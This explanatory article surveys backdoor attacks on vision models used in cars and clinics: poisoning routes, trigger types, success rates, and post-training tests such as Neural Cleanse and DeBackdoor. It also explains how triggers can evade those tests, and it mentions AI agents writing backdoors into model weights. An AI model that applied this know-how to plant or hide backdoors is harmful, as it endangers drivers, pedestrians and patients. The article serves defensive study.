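# Defending a Deployed Vision Model Against Backdoors After Training, in Vehicles and Clinics

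## Backdoors in vision models and what a defender can do after training

A backdoor, often called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that makes a machine-learning model give an answer chosen by an attacker when the input contains a trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. In a vision model, which takes in images and returns labels or the outlines of objects, the trigger can be a small pattern, an everyday object or a change to the whole picture, such as a slight warp. Researchers have built backdoored models for driving and for medical diagnosis, and in both fields the owner may not suspect a problem until the model is in use. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how the field evaluates its defences, note that researchers commonly regard this as the worst case for a defender because the attack has already succeeded.

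### The stop sign and the sticker

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from a detector that finds traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the detector on the mixture. They did this with three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The attack changed only the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and left its architecture alone. In the trained networks, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in view.

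In this attack "speed limit" is the target class, the output the attacker wants on triggered inputs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, so M altered examples out of N give a rate of M/N. Two further numbers describe the finished model, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as probabilities over a set of test images:

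clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Here f is the model, x an image, y its correct label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ASR only over images whose true class is not t. Otherwise, if t were "speed limit", the ASR would count speed-limit signs that the model may simply be classifying correctly.

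The results for the three triggers, in per cent, were these:

| Detector | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, so discarding low-confidence predictions would not have caught this error.

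### Why ordinary validation misses it

Someone who buys a model, or pays another firm to train one, normally tests it on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy is above some threshold. The attacker knows this and designs the backdoor so that the model passes the test.

Song and colleagues give more recent figures for backdoored classifiers trained on German traffic signs in 43 classes. One classifier, whose trigger was a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of the image, had a clean accuracy of 97.51% and an ASR of 94.81%. Another, whose trigger was a smooth warp of the whole image, had a clean accuracy of 97.22% and an ASR of 99.71%. If a buyer ran an acceptance test of 1,000 clean signs on the second model, it would get about 972 right and 28 wrong, and the errors would have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the buyer could also run 1,000 triggered signs from the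 other classes, the model would assign about 997 to the target class. Adding more clean images to the first test would not help, because none of them contains the trigger. Even if five triggered signs were accidentally mixed in with the thousand clean ones, the measured accuracy would fall only from 97.2% to 96.7%.

The stop-sign table contains one trace of the backdoor that a careful buyer might have caught. The detector with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, while its average fell by only 3. But to see that drop, the buyer needs a model without the backdoor for comparison, and a buyer who outsourced the training does not have one.

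Only the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, can calculate the attack success rate (ASR), because a defender in the field does not know the trigger. This limits repair as much as testing. In *Fine-Pruning*, which introduced one of the first repair methods, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found that removing enough of the network stopped the backdoor from working, but the defender could not tell how much was enough.

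### Kinds of trigger, kinds of label

A yellow square is a fixed trigger, the same on every sign, so a defender can look for one pattern that sends images of every class to the same answer. Input-dependent triggers share no such pattern, because the attacker trains a second network to draw a different trigger for each image, and a trigger drawn for one image does not work on another. On the German signs, the input-dependent backdoor of Song and colleagues reached an ASR of 92.35% with 96.55% clean accuracy, so the attacker loses little by hiding the trigger better. The warp falls between these two types. It distorts every image in the same way, but the pixels it changes depend on the picture, and there is no patch to cut out.

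The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that most defences assume fixed trigger patterns and convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models. Abbasi and colleagues report that triggers that blend into the image tend to fail more easily when the scene or the camera changes. An attacker can put a sticker on a real object, but a pattern computed for each image generally has to be added digitally, somewhere between the camera and the model. That point is harder for an outsider to reach in a car than in a hospital network with many machines on it.

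Everyday objects can also act as triggers. Liu and colleagues reproduced an attack on face recognition in which a particular pair of sunglasses made the model identify any wearer as one chosen person. The attack worked on every test image with the trigger, and the model was 97.8% accurate on clean images. They also reproduced a version of the traffic-sign attack that had no target class and made the detector misclassify any sign with a Post-it note on it.

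Backdoor attacks also differ in how they treat labels. In the stop-sign attack, the poisoned pictures have false labels, so a person looking through the training data might notice stop signs labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. In the running example, the attacker would put the stickers on speed-limit signs that are labelled as speed-limit signs. A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong, but the model can still learn to associate the sticker with "speed limit" and misclassify a stop sign that has the sticker on it.

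NIST considers the clean-label attack more realistic but notes that it typically needs more poisoned examples. Song and colleagues, for example, poisoned half of the target-class images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, or 5% of the training set. One of the resulting models had a clean accuracy of 94.72% and an ASR of 99.92%. In that attack, they also distorted the chosen images slightly before adding the trigger, which makes the ordinary features of the class less useful and the trigger easier to learn by comparison.

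### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, because both kinds of attack can use stickers on road signs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong. NIST cites an attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who caused an untampered classifier to misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

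An adversarial attack and a backdoor attack could look the same from the roadside. In an adversarial attack, the attacker has to design a sticker that exploits a weakness left by untampered training, so the sticker's appearance depends on the model. A backdoor attacker chooses the sticker first, then builds a matching weakness into the model. Gu and colleagues point out that this freedom can make the trigger less noticeable. But the attacker has to act twice, once before the model is deployed and once at the scene. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs.

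Defenses against adversarial examples may do nothing about a backdoor. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to respond to particular properties of their inputs. A defender who finds a sticker that makes a model read stop signs as speed limit signs has found a danger, but the model may have that weakness without anyone having planted it.

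### Routes into the model

The first route is the training data. A developer who collects images from public sources, or buys them, may take in poisoned ones without any break-in. Abad and colleagues give the example of someone who puts stickers on real stop signs in the hope that the pictures end up in a training set. (If the people who label those pictures do so honestly, an attacker who wants the speed-limit class would do better to put stickers on speed-limit signs, for the reason just given.)

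A developer can also acquire a backdoor by using a model that someone else trained. An outside firm hired to do the training controls the whole process and can return any weights it likes. A model from a public repository carries a similar risk, and adapting it to a new task may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user would. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean model. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor was much weaker after retraining, but it still reduced performance on signs from a different country and with different classes.

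Finally, a model trained on clean data can still end up with a backdoor if someone alters its weights afterward. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) introduced an attack in which a supplier plants the backdoor by changing weights directly, with no poisoned data. Abbasi and colleagues review hardware attacks that activate or implant a backdoor by flipping a single stored bit. *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, November 2026) showed that AI agents can write backdoors directly into the weights of vision-language models, which relate images to text.

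It is hard to say how often backdoor attacks happen outside a laboratory. NIST judged in March 2025 that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over training. The real cases it lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from incoming data after release. None is a vision system, and a model whose weights stay frozen after release can't be poisoned this way. However, an attacker who edits finished weights does not need control over training.

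### What the defender has to work with

*Follow My Eyes* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that predict where people look in a scene, describes the defender's usual position. The defender has a suspect model and a small set of trusted examples, but not the original training data. The defender also does not know what kind of trigger to expect, how much data the attacker poisoned or what the triggered model will do.

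A defender's options depend on their access to the model. A defender who holds the weights can inspect them, compute how each one affects the output, and change them. A defender who can only send in images and read the answers is mostly limited to probing the model from outside and putting checks around it. A clinic that connects to a diagnostic product run by a vendor may well be in this position, and a carmaker that buys a sealed camera unit could be too.

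Defenses applied after training nearly always assume that the defender has a set of trusted examples, or clean set. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature. It is a strong one, since somebody has to vouch for every image and label. The sets are also small. Song and colleagues gave their repair methods 5% of the training data in the main experiments and 2% in an additional one. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 5% comes to about 25. With so few images, a single extra error changes a class's measured accuracy by four percentage points, so the defender will struggle to tell whether a repair has damaged any one class.

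Replacing a backdoored model with a newly trained one may be impractical. Song and colleagues note that the owner may not have the original data, may not be able to afford the computation, or may face constraints in deployment. If the backdoor came from the training data, retraining on the same data will reintroduce it. Even a hospital or fleet operator that can eventually replace the model has to decide what to do with it in the meantime.

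### Four places to intervene

The owner can start by testing the model for a backdoor. One approach is trigger inversion, which uses the model's gradients or outputs to search for a pattern that acts as a trigger. For the traffic-sign detector, the search would ideally find something like a small yellow square that shifts the model's prediction for every sign towards "speed limit". Finding a trigger gives the owner reason to act, but finding none is less informative because the search covers only the kinds of trigger its designers thought of.

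Repair means trying to remove the backdoor by changing the model's weights or structure or, in a vision-language model, the short learned prompt that adapts it to a task. Both testing and repair can be done offline, with no strict time limit. The owner can also attempt a repair without having found a trigger. Any loss of performance on clean inputs then becomes important, because the model may not have had a backdoor.

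A runtime defence leaves the model unchanged and checks or corrects each image, or some internal signal, while the model is in use. For example, it might flag the stickered stop sign as suspicious, or mask the sticker before the image reaches the detector. This suits an owner who cannot alter the weights. But the check has to keep up with the camera, and Abbasi and colleagues warn of added delay and false alarms. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it, may get past a runtime check or a repair.

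The remaining option is to accept that the model will sometimes give the attacker's answer and to limit the effects of that answer. If the model reports a speed limit sign at a junction where the car's map shows a stop sign, the car can disregard the model and slow down or stop. This is a fallback, a safe action the system takes when it can no longer rely on the model. In a clinic, the fallback may be to refer the scan to a radiologist. These measures depend less than the others on guessing what the trigger looks like, but they work only where the system has some independent evidence about the sign or scan and the wrong answer is suspicious enough to prompt a check.

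## Backdoors demonstrated in driving and diagnostic models

The Post-it note experiment ended with a wrong label on a photograph and did not test a moving car. A driving system detects what is around it, predicts how the scene will change, plans a path, and then steers and brakes, so a backdoor in the detector leads to a crash only if the error survives the later steps. In a clinic, there are usually fewer steps, and the last is often a person reading the model's output. Researchers have since built backdoors for both settings, some triggered by ordinary things such as a backpack or a patch of mud, but most stopped measuring the effects well before the last step.

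### Pedestrians, lanes and LiDAR

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, trained two pedestrian detectors to overlook anyone partly hidden by a black backpack. Their attacker can alter a small share of the training images and annotations, as a dishonest labelling firm could, but has no access to the training code. The researchers first added the backpack to street images digitally. On average, the backdoored detectors missed 75.1% of the pedestrians partly hidden by the backpack in KITTI, a standard set of driving images, and 97.1% in CityPersons, a set focused on people in city streets.

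These rates overstate the effect of the backdoor itself, because a backpack hides part of a person and makes any detector less accurate. On KITTI, the backpack lowered the average precision of one detector without the backdoor from 42.5 to 32.6. Average precision is a score that rewards finding every pedestrian without false alarms. The backdoored version of the same detector fell from 42.2 to 13.0, so about a third of its fall would probably have happened anyway. Backdooring the other detector also lowered its average precision on KITTI images without the backpack, from 41.4 to 34.1, and a buyer with a reference figure could have noticed the drop.

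Li and colleagues then used an iPhone to photograph people with a real backpack, indoors and outdoors and at several distances. The backdoored detector missed these people, but the researchers give no success rate for the photographs. The attack failed once the person had turned by 90 degrees. If the person started out facing the camera, that is a side view, which a car's camera gets when someone crosses the road in front of it.

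Lane detection, which finds the markings that a car steers by, was an earlier target. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced the first physical backdoor in such a system, planted by poisoning the training set, and tested it on large datasets and physical vehicles. One weakness of a fixed pattern on the road is that its shape in the image changes as the car approaches. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a backdoor that mud spots of various shapes, on the road or the lens, can activate. In digital and physical tests, its attack success rate was on average 25.15% higher than that of the attacks they compared it with. Mud also gets onto lenses naturally, so such a backdoor could activate with no attacker nearby.

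Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack that looks much like a backdoor from the outside. Dirt-like patterns on the road make an untampered lane-keeping system steer left. This is an adversarial example, as are the other physical attacks they describe on pedestrian detectors and sign classifiers. There are plenty of physical attacks on vehicle vision, but much less physical evidence for backdoors.

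The best-controlled physical test concerns LiDAR, a laser scanner that produces a 3D point cloud. *LidarFooler* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that identify objects from their point clouds. The attacker poisons part of a third-party dataset without knowing which model the victim will train on it, and later places a few small spheres on an object to trigger the backdoor. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 93% on stored 3D shapes and 86% with a real scanner in ten indoor and ten outdoor scenes. Clean accuracy in the real-scanner test was 93%.

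Wang and colleagues also checked whether the spheres would confuse any classifier. The ASR was only 9% when they put the same spheres in other positions, and 8% when they showed the correct arrangement to models without the backdoor. This is good evidence that the attack succeeded because of the learned trigger. But these physical tests mainly used a chair. The researchers explain that they lacked the resources to test more, and they do not claim that the attack would succeed as often with other objects. Unlike the chair, cars and cyclists move and are usually farther away.

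### From a wrong prediction to a wrong manoeuvre

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates backdoors in simulated driving. The attacks target driving policies, which are models that turn a description of the surroundings directly into steering and throttle. The trigger is the movement of other vehicles, such as two cars passing the victim at the same moment. The attacker can change the recorded driving data from which the policy learns, including the actions and rewards. After that, the attacker only needs to produce the trigger by driving near the victim. When the trigger occurred, the victim's car suddenly turned left or, in another version of the attack, braked.

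The attack poisoned 10% of the training data, and each test covered 100 simulated trips. With the two-car trigger, the car failed to reach its destination on every trip at all three levels of difficulty. Without the trigger, the same policy failed on 0%, 15% and 33% of trips, compared with 0%, 23% and 18% for a policy trained on clean data, so ordinary driving tests would reveal little sign of the backdoor, except perhaps on the hardest roads. A more complex trigger, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, was less reliable, causing failure on 90%, 73% and 56% of trips.

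In an early version of the attack, the policy also reacted to manoeuvres that merely resembled the trigger, such as a single car passing, and failed on 78% to 100% of those trips. Chen and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 13% or less by refining the poisoned data. A less careful attacker could leave a backdoor that keeps activating in normal traffic, and the owner might discover it by investigating the crashes.

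The simulator gave these policies clean descriptions of the scene, including the car's heading and speed, whereas a real car must rely on camera images or raw lidar data. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoored policy can make a journey fail, but not that a camera-based system would recognise the trigger.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which uses recent camera frames to predict how the scene will develop. A second model plans the car's path from that prediction. The attacker supplied a small share of the video clips used to adapt the world model and did not alter the planner or its training labels. The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet. The backdoored world model predicted that the rider would disappear and leave the road clear.

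With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests where the rider was visible in all four input frames. The planner kept going where it should have yielded in 90.3% of these tests, and both failures occurred together in 86.2%. For a world model without the backdoor, the rates were 18.8%, 17.5% and 12.5%. When the tests included clips where the rider appeared in only some of the frames, the poisoned model's rate for both failures together fell to 64.8%. On clean footage, the poisoned system scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one on both the quality of its predicted video and the accuracy of its planned paths.

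People who only roughly match the trigger would also be at risk, because a rider in blue produced the combined failure in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues edited the rider into stored clips, though they call it a physical trigger. They scored the planned path without letting a car follow it, so a car that started on the wrong path had no chance to correct itself a moment later. They also did not measure collisions.

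Planning and braking remain the least tested parts of the chain. Li and colleagues test only as far as missed detections, Wang and colleagues as far as wrong labels, and Shuai and colleagues as far as a planned path. Chen and colleagues follow the error through to the car's movements but leave out the cameras. This gap could make the attacks look more dangerous than they are, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find the same person in the next, and another sensor may still stop the car. Wang and colleagues say they have not shown that their attack works against systems that combine LiDAR with cameras. But the planner in *BadDreamer* was trained only on clean paths and still drove towards the rider, so a component trained on clean data does not necessarily catch an error from earlier in the chain.

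### Skin images, scans and X-rays

All the medical demonstrations used stored images. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt at a trigger that would suit several kinds of medical image. An image can be expressed as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness down to fine detail. FIBA's frequency-based trigger changes the strength of the broadest waves but not their positions, so outlines stay in place and the image looks nearly the same. The attacker has to take part in training. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a hospital entrusting its patient data to an outside firm, and of federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their records.

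The attack's success depended heavily on the task. On photographs of skin lesions, the model assigned 99.5% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen diagnosis. On kidney scans, it marked 71.4% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney. In endoscopy video, where the aim was to make the model mistake image flaws for surgical instruments, the ASR was only 16.6%. People who cite this work as evidence that medical models are vulnerable tend to have the skin-lesion figure in mind, which is the highest of the three.

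Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, studied backdoor attacks on MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. MedCLIP learns by matching images with written findings that have the same label, even if they come from different patients. One false label therefore ties an X-ray to many wrong texts, and Jin and colleagues argue that this amplifies the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. In their scenario, an attacker downloads the released model, alters it and uploads it to a public repository, where a hospital might download it.

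On COVIDX, a set of X-rays from people with and without Covid, a small white square at the bottom of the image gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 99%. On RSNA, a pneumonia set, a black square in the corner gave only 47% to 63%. RSNA has two classes, so random guessing would pick the target class about half the time, and the black square may have had very little effect. The frequency-based trigger exceeded 99% on both sets. The paper gives the share of poisoned data as 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% in the results and 5% in the conclusion, so it is unclear how little was enough.

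Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, left the model's weights alone and put the backdoor into the learned prompt. They imagine a hospital that sends a few labelled images to a service provider and asks for a prompt suited to its task. A malicious provider returns one that works well on clean images and obeys a trigger, in this case faint noise across the whole image together with a small patch. Hanif and colleagues tested four medical models on six datasets, three of chest X-rays and three of tissue samples. On one set of colon tissue, eight poisoned images out of 288 were enough for an ASR above 90%. (The paper calls this a 5% poisoning rate, but it is 2.8%.)

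The table gives selected results in per cent. The clean score is accuracy, except for kidney scans (overlap between the predicted and true tumour) and endoscopy (average precision). Ranges cover two versions of MedCLIP built on different image networks.

| Attack and images | ASR | Clean score with backdoor | Clean score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, skin lesions | 99.5 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
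| Feng and colleagues, kidney tumours | 71.4 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| Feng and colleagues, endoscopy | 16.6 | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, COVIDX, square | 99.4–99.5 | 79.3–79.7 | – |
| Jin and colleagues, RSNA, square | 47.3–63.2 | 70.6–75.5 | – |
| Hanif and colleagues, MedCLIP, Covid X-rays | 99.4 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Hanif and colleagues, MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 99.1 | 47.2 | 58.5 |
| Hanif and colleagues, BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 99.8 | 62.0 | 58.2 |

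The poisoned prompt lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on the MIMIC X-rays. On the other two datasets, clean accuracy changed little or rose.

The attack in *BAPLe* is also hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. The attacker adjusts the noise to suit the frozen model, so some of the attack's strength may come from weaknesses left by clean training. For comparison, Hanif and colleagues tested a plain fixed patch with a poisoned prompt. On BioMedCLIP, a model trained on many kinds of medical image, this reached an ASR of 94% to 100% on the three X-ray sets. On MedCLIP it reached only 28% to 51%. A prompt can evidently carry a backdoor without specially fitted noise, at least in some models. If the prompt is the problem, the hospital can replace it without changing the model.

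### How few poisoned images, and who could insert them

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples typically suffice for an attack success rate of at least 60%. For the convolutional networks common in medical imaging, the range was 70% to 95%. According to the review, success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset, so a network trained on a million images would need about as many (200 to 400) as one trained on 10,000. The review attributes this to training going through the data several times. With 250 poisoned images and three to five passes, the model is trained on the trigger 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of how many clean images the dataset contains.

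If this is right, hospitals cannot dilute an attack by collecting more data. But the evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks, many of them built on everyday photographs, and only some of the imaging studies used medical data. The demonstrations described above also don't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Li and colleagues raised the ASR of one detector from 66.7% to 95.8% by poisoning 40% of the pedestrians instead of 5%, but on a dataset of fixed size the number and the share rise together. The eight images in *BAPLe* fall far below the range, presumably because the hospital supplied so few. It seems safe to conclude that a large dataset is not a defence in itself, but a fixed threshold of a few hundred images is much less certain.

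Abtahi lists people in ordinary jobs who could insert these backdoors: radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. The review assumes that they have no access to the model's code or the training machines and can alter only the data they handle at work. In one hypothetical scenario, somebody with access to the hospital's imaging archive slips 250 to 300 altered images into the data on which a pneumonia detector regularly retrains. The detector then misses pneumonia in patients from a particular group. Abtahi rates confidence in this scenario as medium, and it depends on the hospital retraining the model on its own archive.

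### Roads and image archives

An attacker on the road normally cannot edit what the camera records. Chen and colleagues point out that the attacker has to place something in the scene, where distance, angle and light change how it looks. In a hospital, someone with access to the imaging archive can make an identical change to every file, and that change can reach the model unaltered. Success rates measured on stored images should therefore carry over better to hospitals than to roads. The hard part for a hospital attacker is getting access, which a technician may already have and an outsider may not.

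Natural triggers weaken this contrast, as well as the earlier point that a backdoor attacker has to act twice. Backpacks, mud and delivery riders already appear in traffic. In the pneumonia scenario, patients carry the trigger because the model responds to characteristics of their group. An attacker who does not care which individual is harmed can therefore poison the data once and does not have to act again.

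Poisoning is also harder to spot in medical data. Jin and colleagues note that medical datasets often contain many wrong labels and that ordinary X-rays and endoscopy pictures have marks that resemble patch triggers. A reviewer who finds twenty mislabelled X-rays in such a dataset has little reason to suspect an attack. Many medical datasets are also small, which helps the attacker because the same number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of the data. For example, 250 poisoned images are 2.5% of a set of 10,000 but 0.025% of a set of a million. Small datasets also leave the defender with fewer trusted images for a clean set.

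Attackers also stand to gain different things in the two sectors. Abtahi considers attackers who want to harm particular groups of patients, sabotage an institution, damage a rival health system or make money. In a scenario about falsified patient records, the suspects include insurers that want to pay fewer claims and drug companies that want more prescriptions. Such a fraud makes money only while nobody notices, so the attacker has a reason to keep every error plausible.

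The motive in driving is less clear. Li and colleagues describe attackers who carry the trigger themselves to evade detection, but a pedestrian gains nothing from being invisible to a car. The attack makes more sense if the aim is to hurt somebody else or embarrass a carmaker. Chen and colleagues describe a more coherent scenario, in which the attacker stays safe and inconspicuous in one car while another car crashes, and might need the backdoor to work only once.

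### The record of real attacks

None of the works described here documents a backdoor attack on a vehicle in service or a diagnostic device in clinical use. Abtahi states that the hospital scenarios are projections, not documented incidents, and the real poisoning cases NIST lists do not involve vision systems. Gupta and Passerone cite two real accidents as examples of how fragile machine perception can be: a fatal one in Florida with a Tesla on Autopilot, and a collision between a self-driving Uber car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They do not suggest that anyone had tampered with the models.

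The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a successful one would look like an ordinary error. Even without a backdoor, the system in *BadDreamer* failed to predict and yield to the rider in one test out of eight. An investigator watching crash footage would see a person with a backpack, or some mud on the lens, and neither is suspicious. To find the backdoor, the investigator would have to run the scene through the suspect model with and without the object, which requires access to the model and a reason to try this. If the trigger was a pair of passing cars, the only trace may be a few seconds of video showing apparently normal driving.

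In medicine, the harm may show up only in statistics. Abtahi estimates, from expert judgement rather than observed cases, that hospitals would commonly need six to twelve months to notice a poisoned model, and sometimes years. If the errors fall mainly on one group of patients, staff may attribute them to known inequalities in care. Privacy rules also make it harder to compare cases across patients and hospitals, and regulators rarely require tests of clinical models against deliberate attacks.

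Someone would probably have noticed by now if a backdoor had caused many similar crashes, so the lack of reports is some evidence against large, repeated attacks on the road. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that somebody has used once, or one that causes a few extra missed diagnoses each month.

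## Testing a trained model for a backdoor

An owner who has no suspicious crash or scan to investigate has to look for a trigger without knowing what it is. Most tests rely on the fact that a working backdoor gives the attacker an unusually easy way to make the model classify almost any image as the target class. A test can search for this shortcut by trying out triggers or look for traces of it in the weights.

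### Trigger inversion

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the best-known search. It is old for this field, but *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained image models, still includes it among its tests. The method describes a trigger by a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel is overwritten on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

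x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the search uses the model's gradients to find the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the images in the clean set. The loss ℓ is large when the model f does not assign x′ to class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels overwritten, and λ sets how much the search favours small masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ as the search ran, so that the finished trigger still sent more than 99% of clean images to t.

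The search usually has to cover much of the sign for an ordinary class, but it should find a pattern no bigger than the real trigger for the attacker's target class. On a classifier of German traffic signs whose trigger was a white four-by-four-pixel square, the search found a pattern in the same place with a mask size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger.

The test then asks whether any class has an abnormally small mask. It takes the median mask size, measures how far each class lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. Each class gets a score:

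anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a classifier's seven classes have masks of 15, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84 and 91 pixels. The median is 75, the distances from it are 60, 13, 5, 0, 5, 9 and 16, and their median, the MAD, is 9. The class with the 15-pixel mask has an index of 60 / (1.4826 × 9), or 4.5, so the test flags it. The class with the next smallest mask has an index of only 0.97.

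Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model scored above 3, and every clean one scored below 2.

### Backdoors that escape the search

In the example, a slightly larger trigger could defeat the test. If the smallest mask came out at 50 pixels, its index would be 1.9 and the model would pass. Wang and colleagues saw this happen on the German signs once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.

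An attacker can also plant several backdoors. If four of the seven classes had masks of 15, 18, 20 and 22 pixels, the median would drop to 22 and the small masks would look normal. On the 43 German sign classes, detection became unreliable once more than eight had backdoors. The search still recovered the triggers, and a person looking through the results could have noticed them.

Diagnostic models often have few classes, and the outlier test cannot work with only two. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one mask is. The owner of a model that sorts X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal" would have to judge the masks another way, for example by comparing them with those of a similar clean model.

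Input-dependent triggers escape tests that search for a single small pattern, because no such pattern works on every image. The backdoor in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% on German traffic signs and passed Neural Cleanse.

Image-wide changes cause a similar problem, because a mask has to cover most of the picture to imitate them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that inversion methods assuming a fixed pattern miss changes of image style. Making a fixed pattern fainter can also help a backdoor evade inversion. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the target class had an index of 0.50 on the German signs and stayed below 2 on five other datasets. One backdoored model in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel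 Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) scored 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32.

A source-specific trigger, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs, works only on images from certain classes. A search for one trigger that makes the model assign images from every class to the same target class will probably miss it. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked in their one trial, on handwritten digits. For 43 sign classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

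The search can also find triggers that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a near-perfect trigger for a class that had not been poisoned, and a pattern recovered for the "airplane" class that looked like an airplane. The paper also notes that the search can get stuck and miss the patch triggers it was designed to find.

### Testing through the outputs alone

Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which require access to the model's weights. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a developer who can only run the model. The test needs the model's score for every class, about 32 clean images and a list of trigger types, such as patches, blended patterns and warps.

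For each class and trigger type, DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger and changes it a little at a time, for instance by moving a patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps changes that raise the ASR. Early on it also accepts some that lower it, so that the search does not settle on a poor trigger too soon. With 32 images the ASR moves in jumps, and most small improvements would not register, so the search uses a smoothed version:

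smoothed ASR = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−kδ))

Here δ is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and k sets how closely the result follows the ordinary ASR. The test flags the model if the best trigger's result exceeds a threshold, typically 95%. Because it judges each class separately, it avoids the trouble the outlier test has when there are only two classes or many target classes.

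DeBackdoor can search for the small grid of numbers that defines each warp. It also detected models with input-dependent noise triggers, because training had made them respond to a fixed noise pattern as well.

The table shows the percentage of backdoored German traffic-sign classifiers that each test detected, then the percentage of clean ones it wrongly flagged. FreeEagle is an older test that needs the model's weights but no images. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the other tests from earlier work.

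| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on all classes | 100 / 0 | 99 / 3 | 100 / 0 |
| Blended pattern, all classes | 100 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 0 |
| Image filter, all classes | 51 / 5 | 100 / 3 | 96 / 4 |
| Patch, one source class | 21 / 5 | 89 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 33 / 5 | 76 / 4 | 76 / 0 |
| Image filter, one source class | 4 / 5 | 84 / 5 | 74 / 4 |

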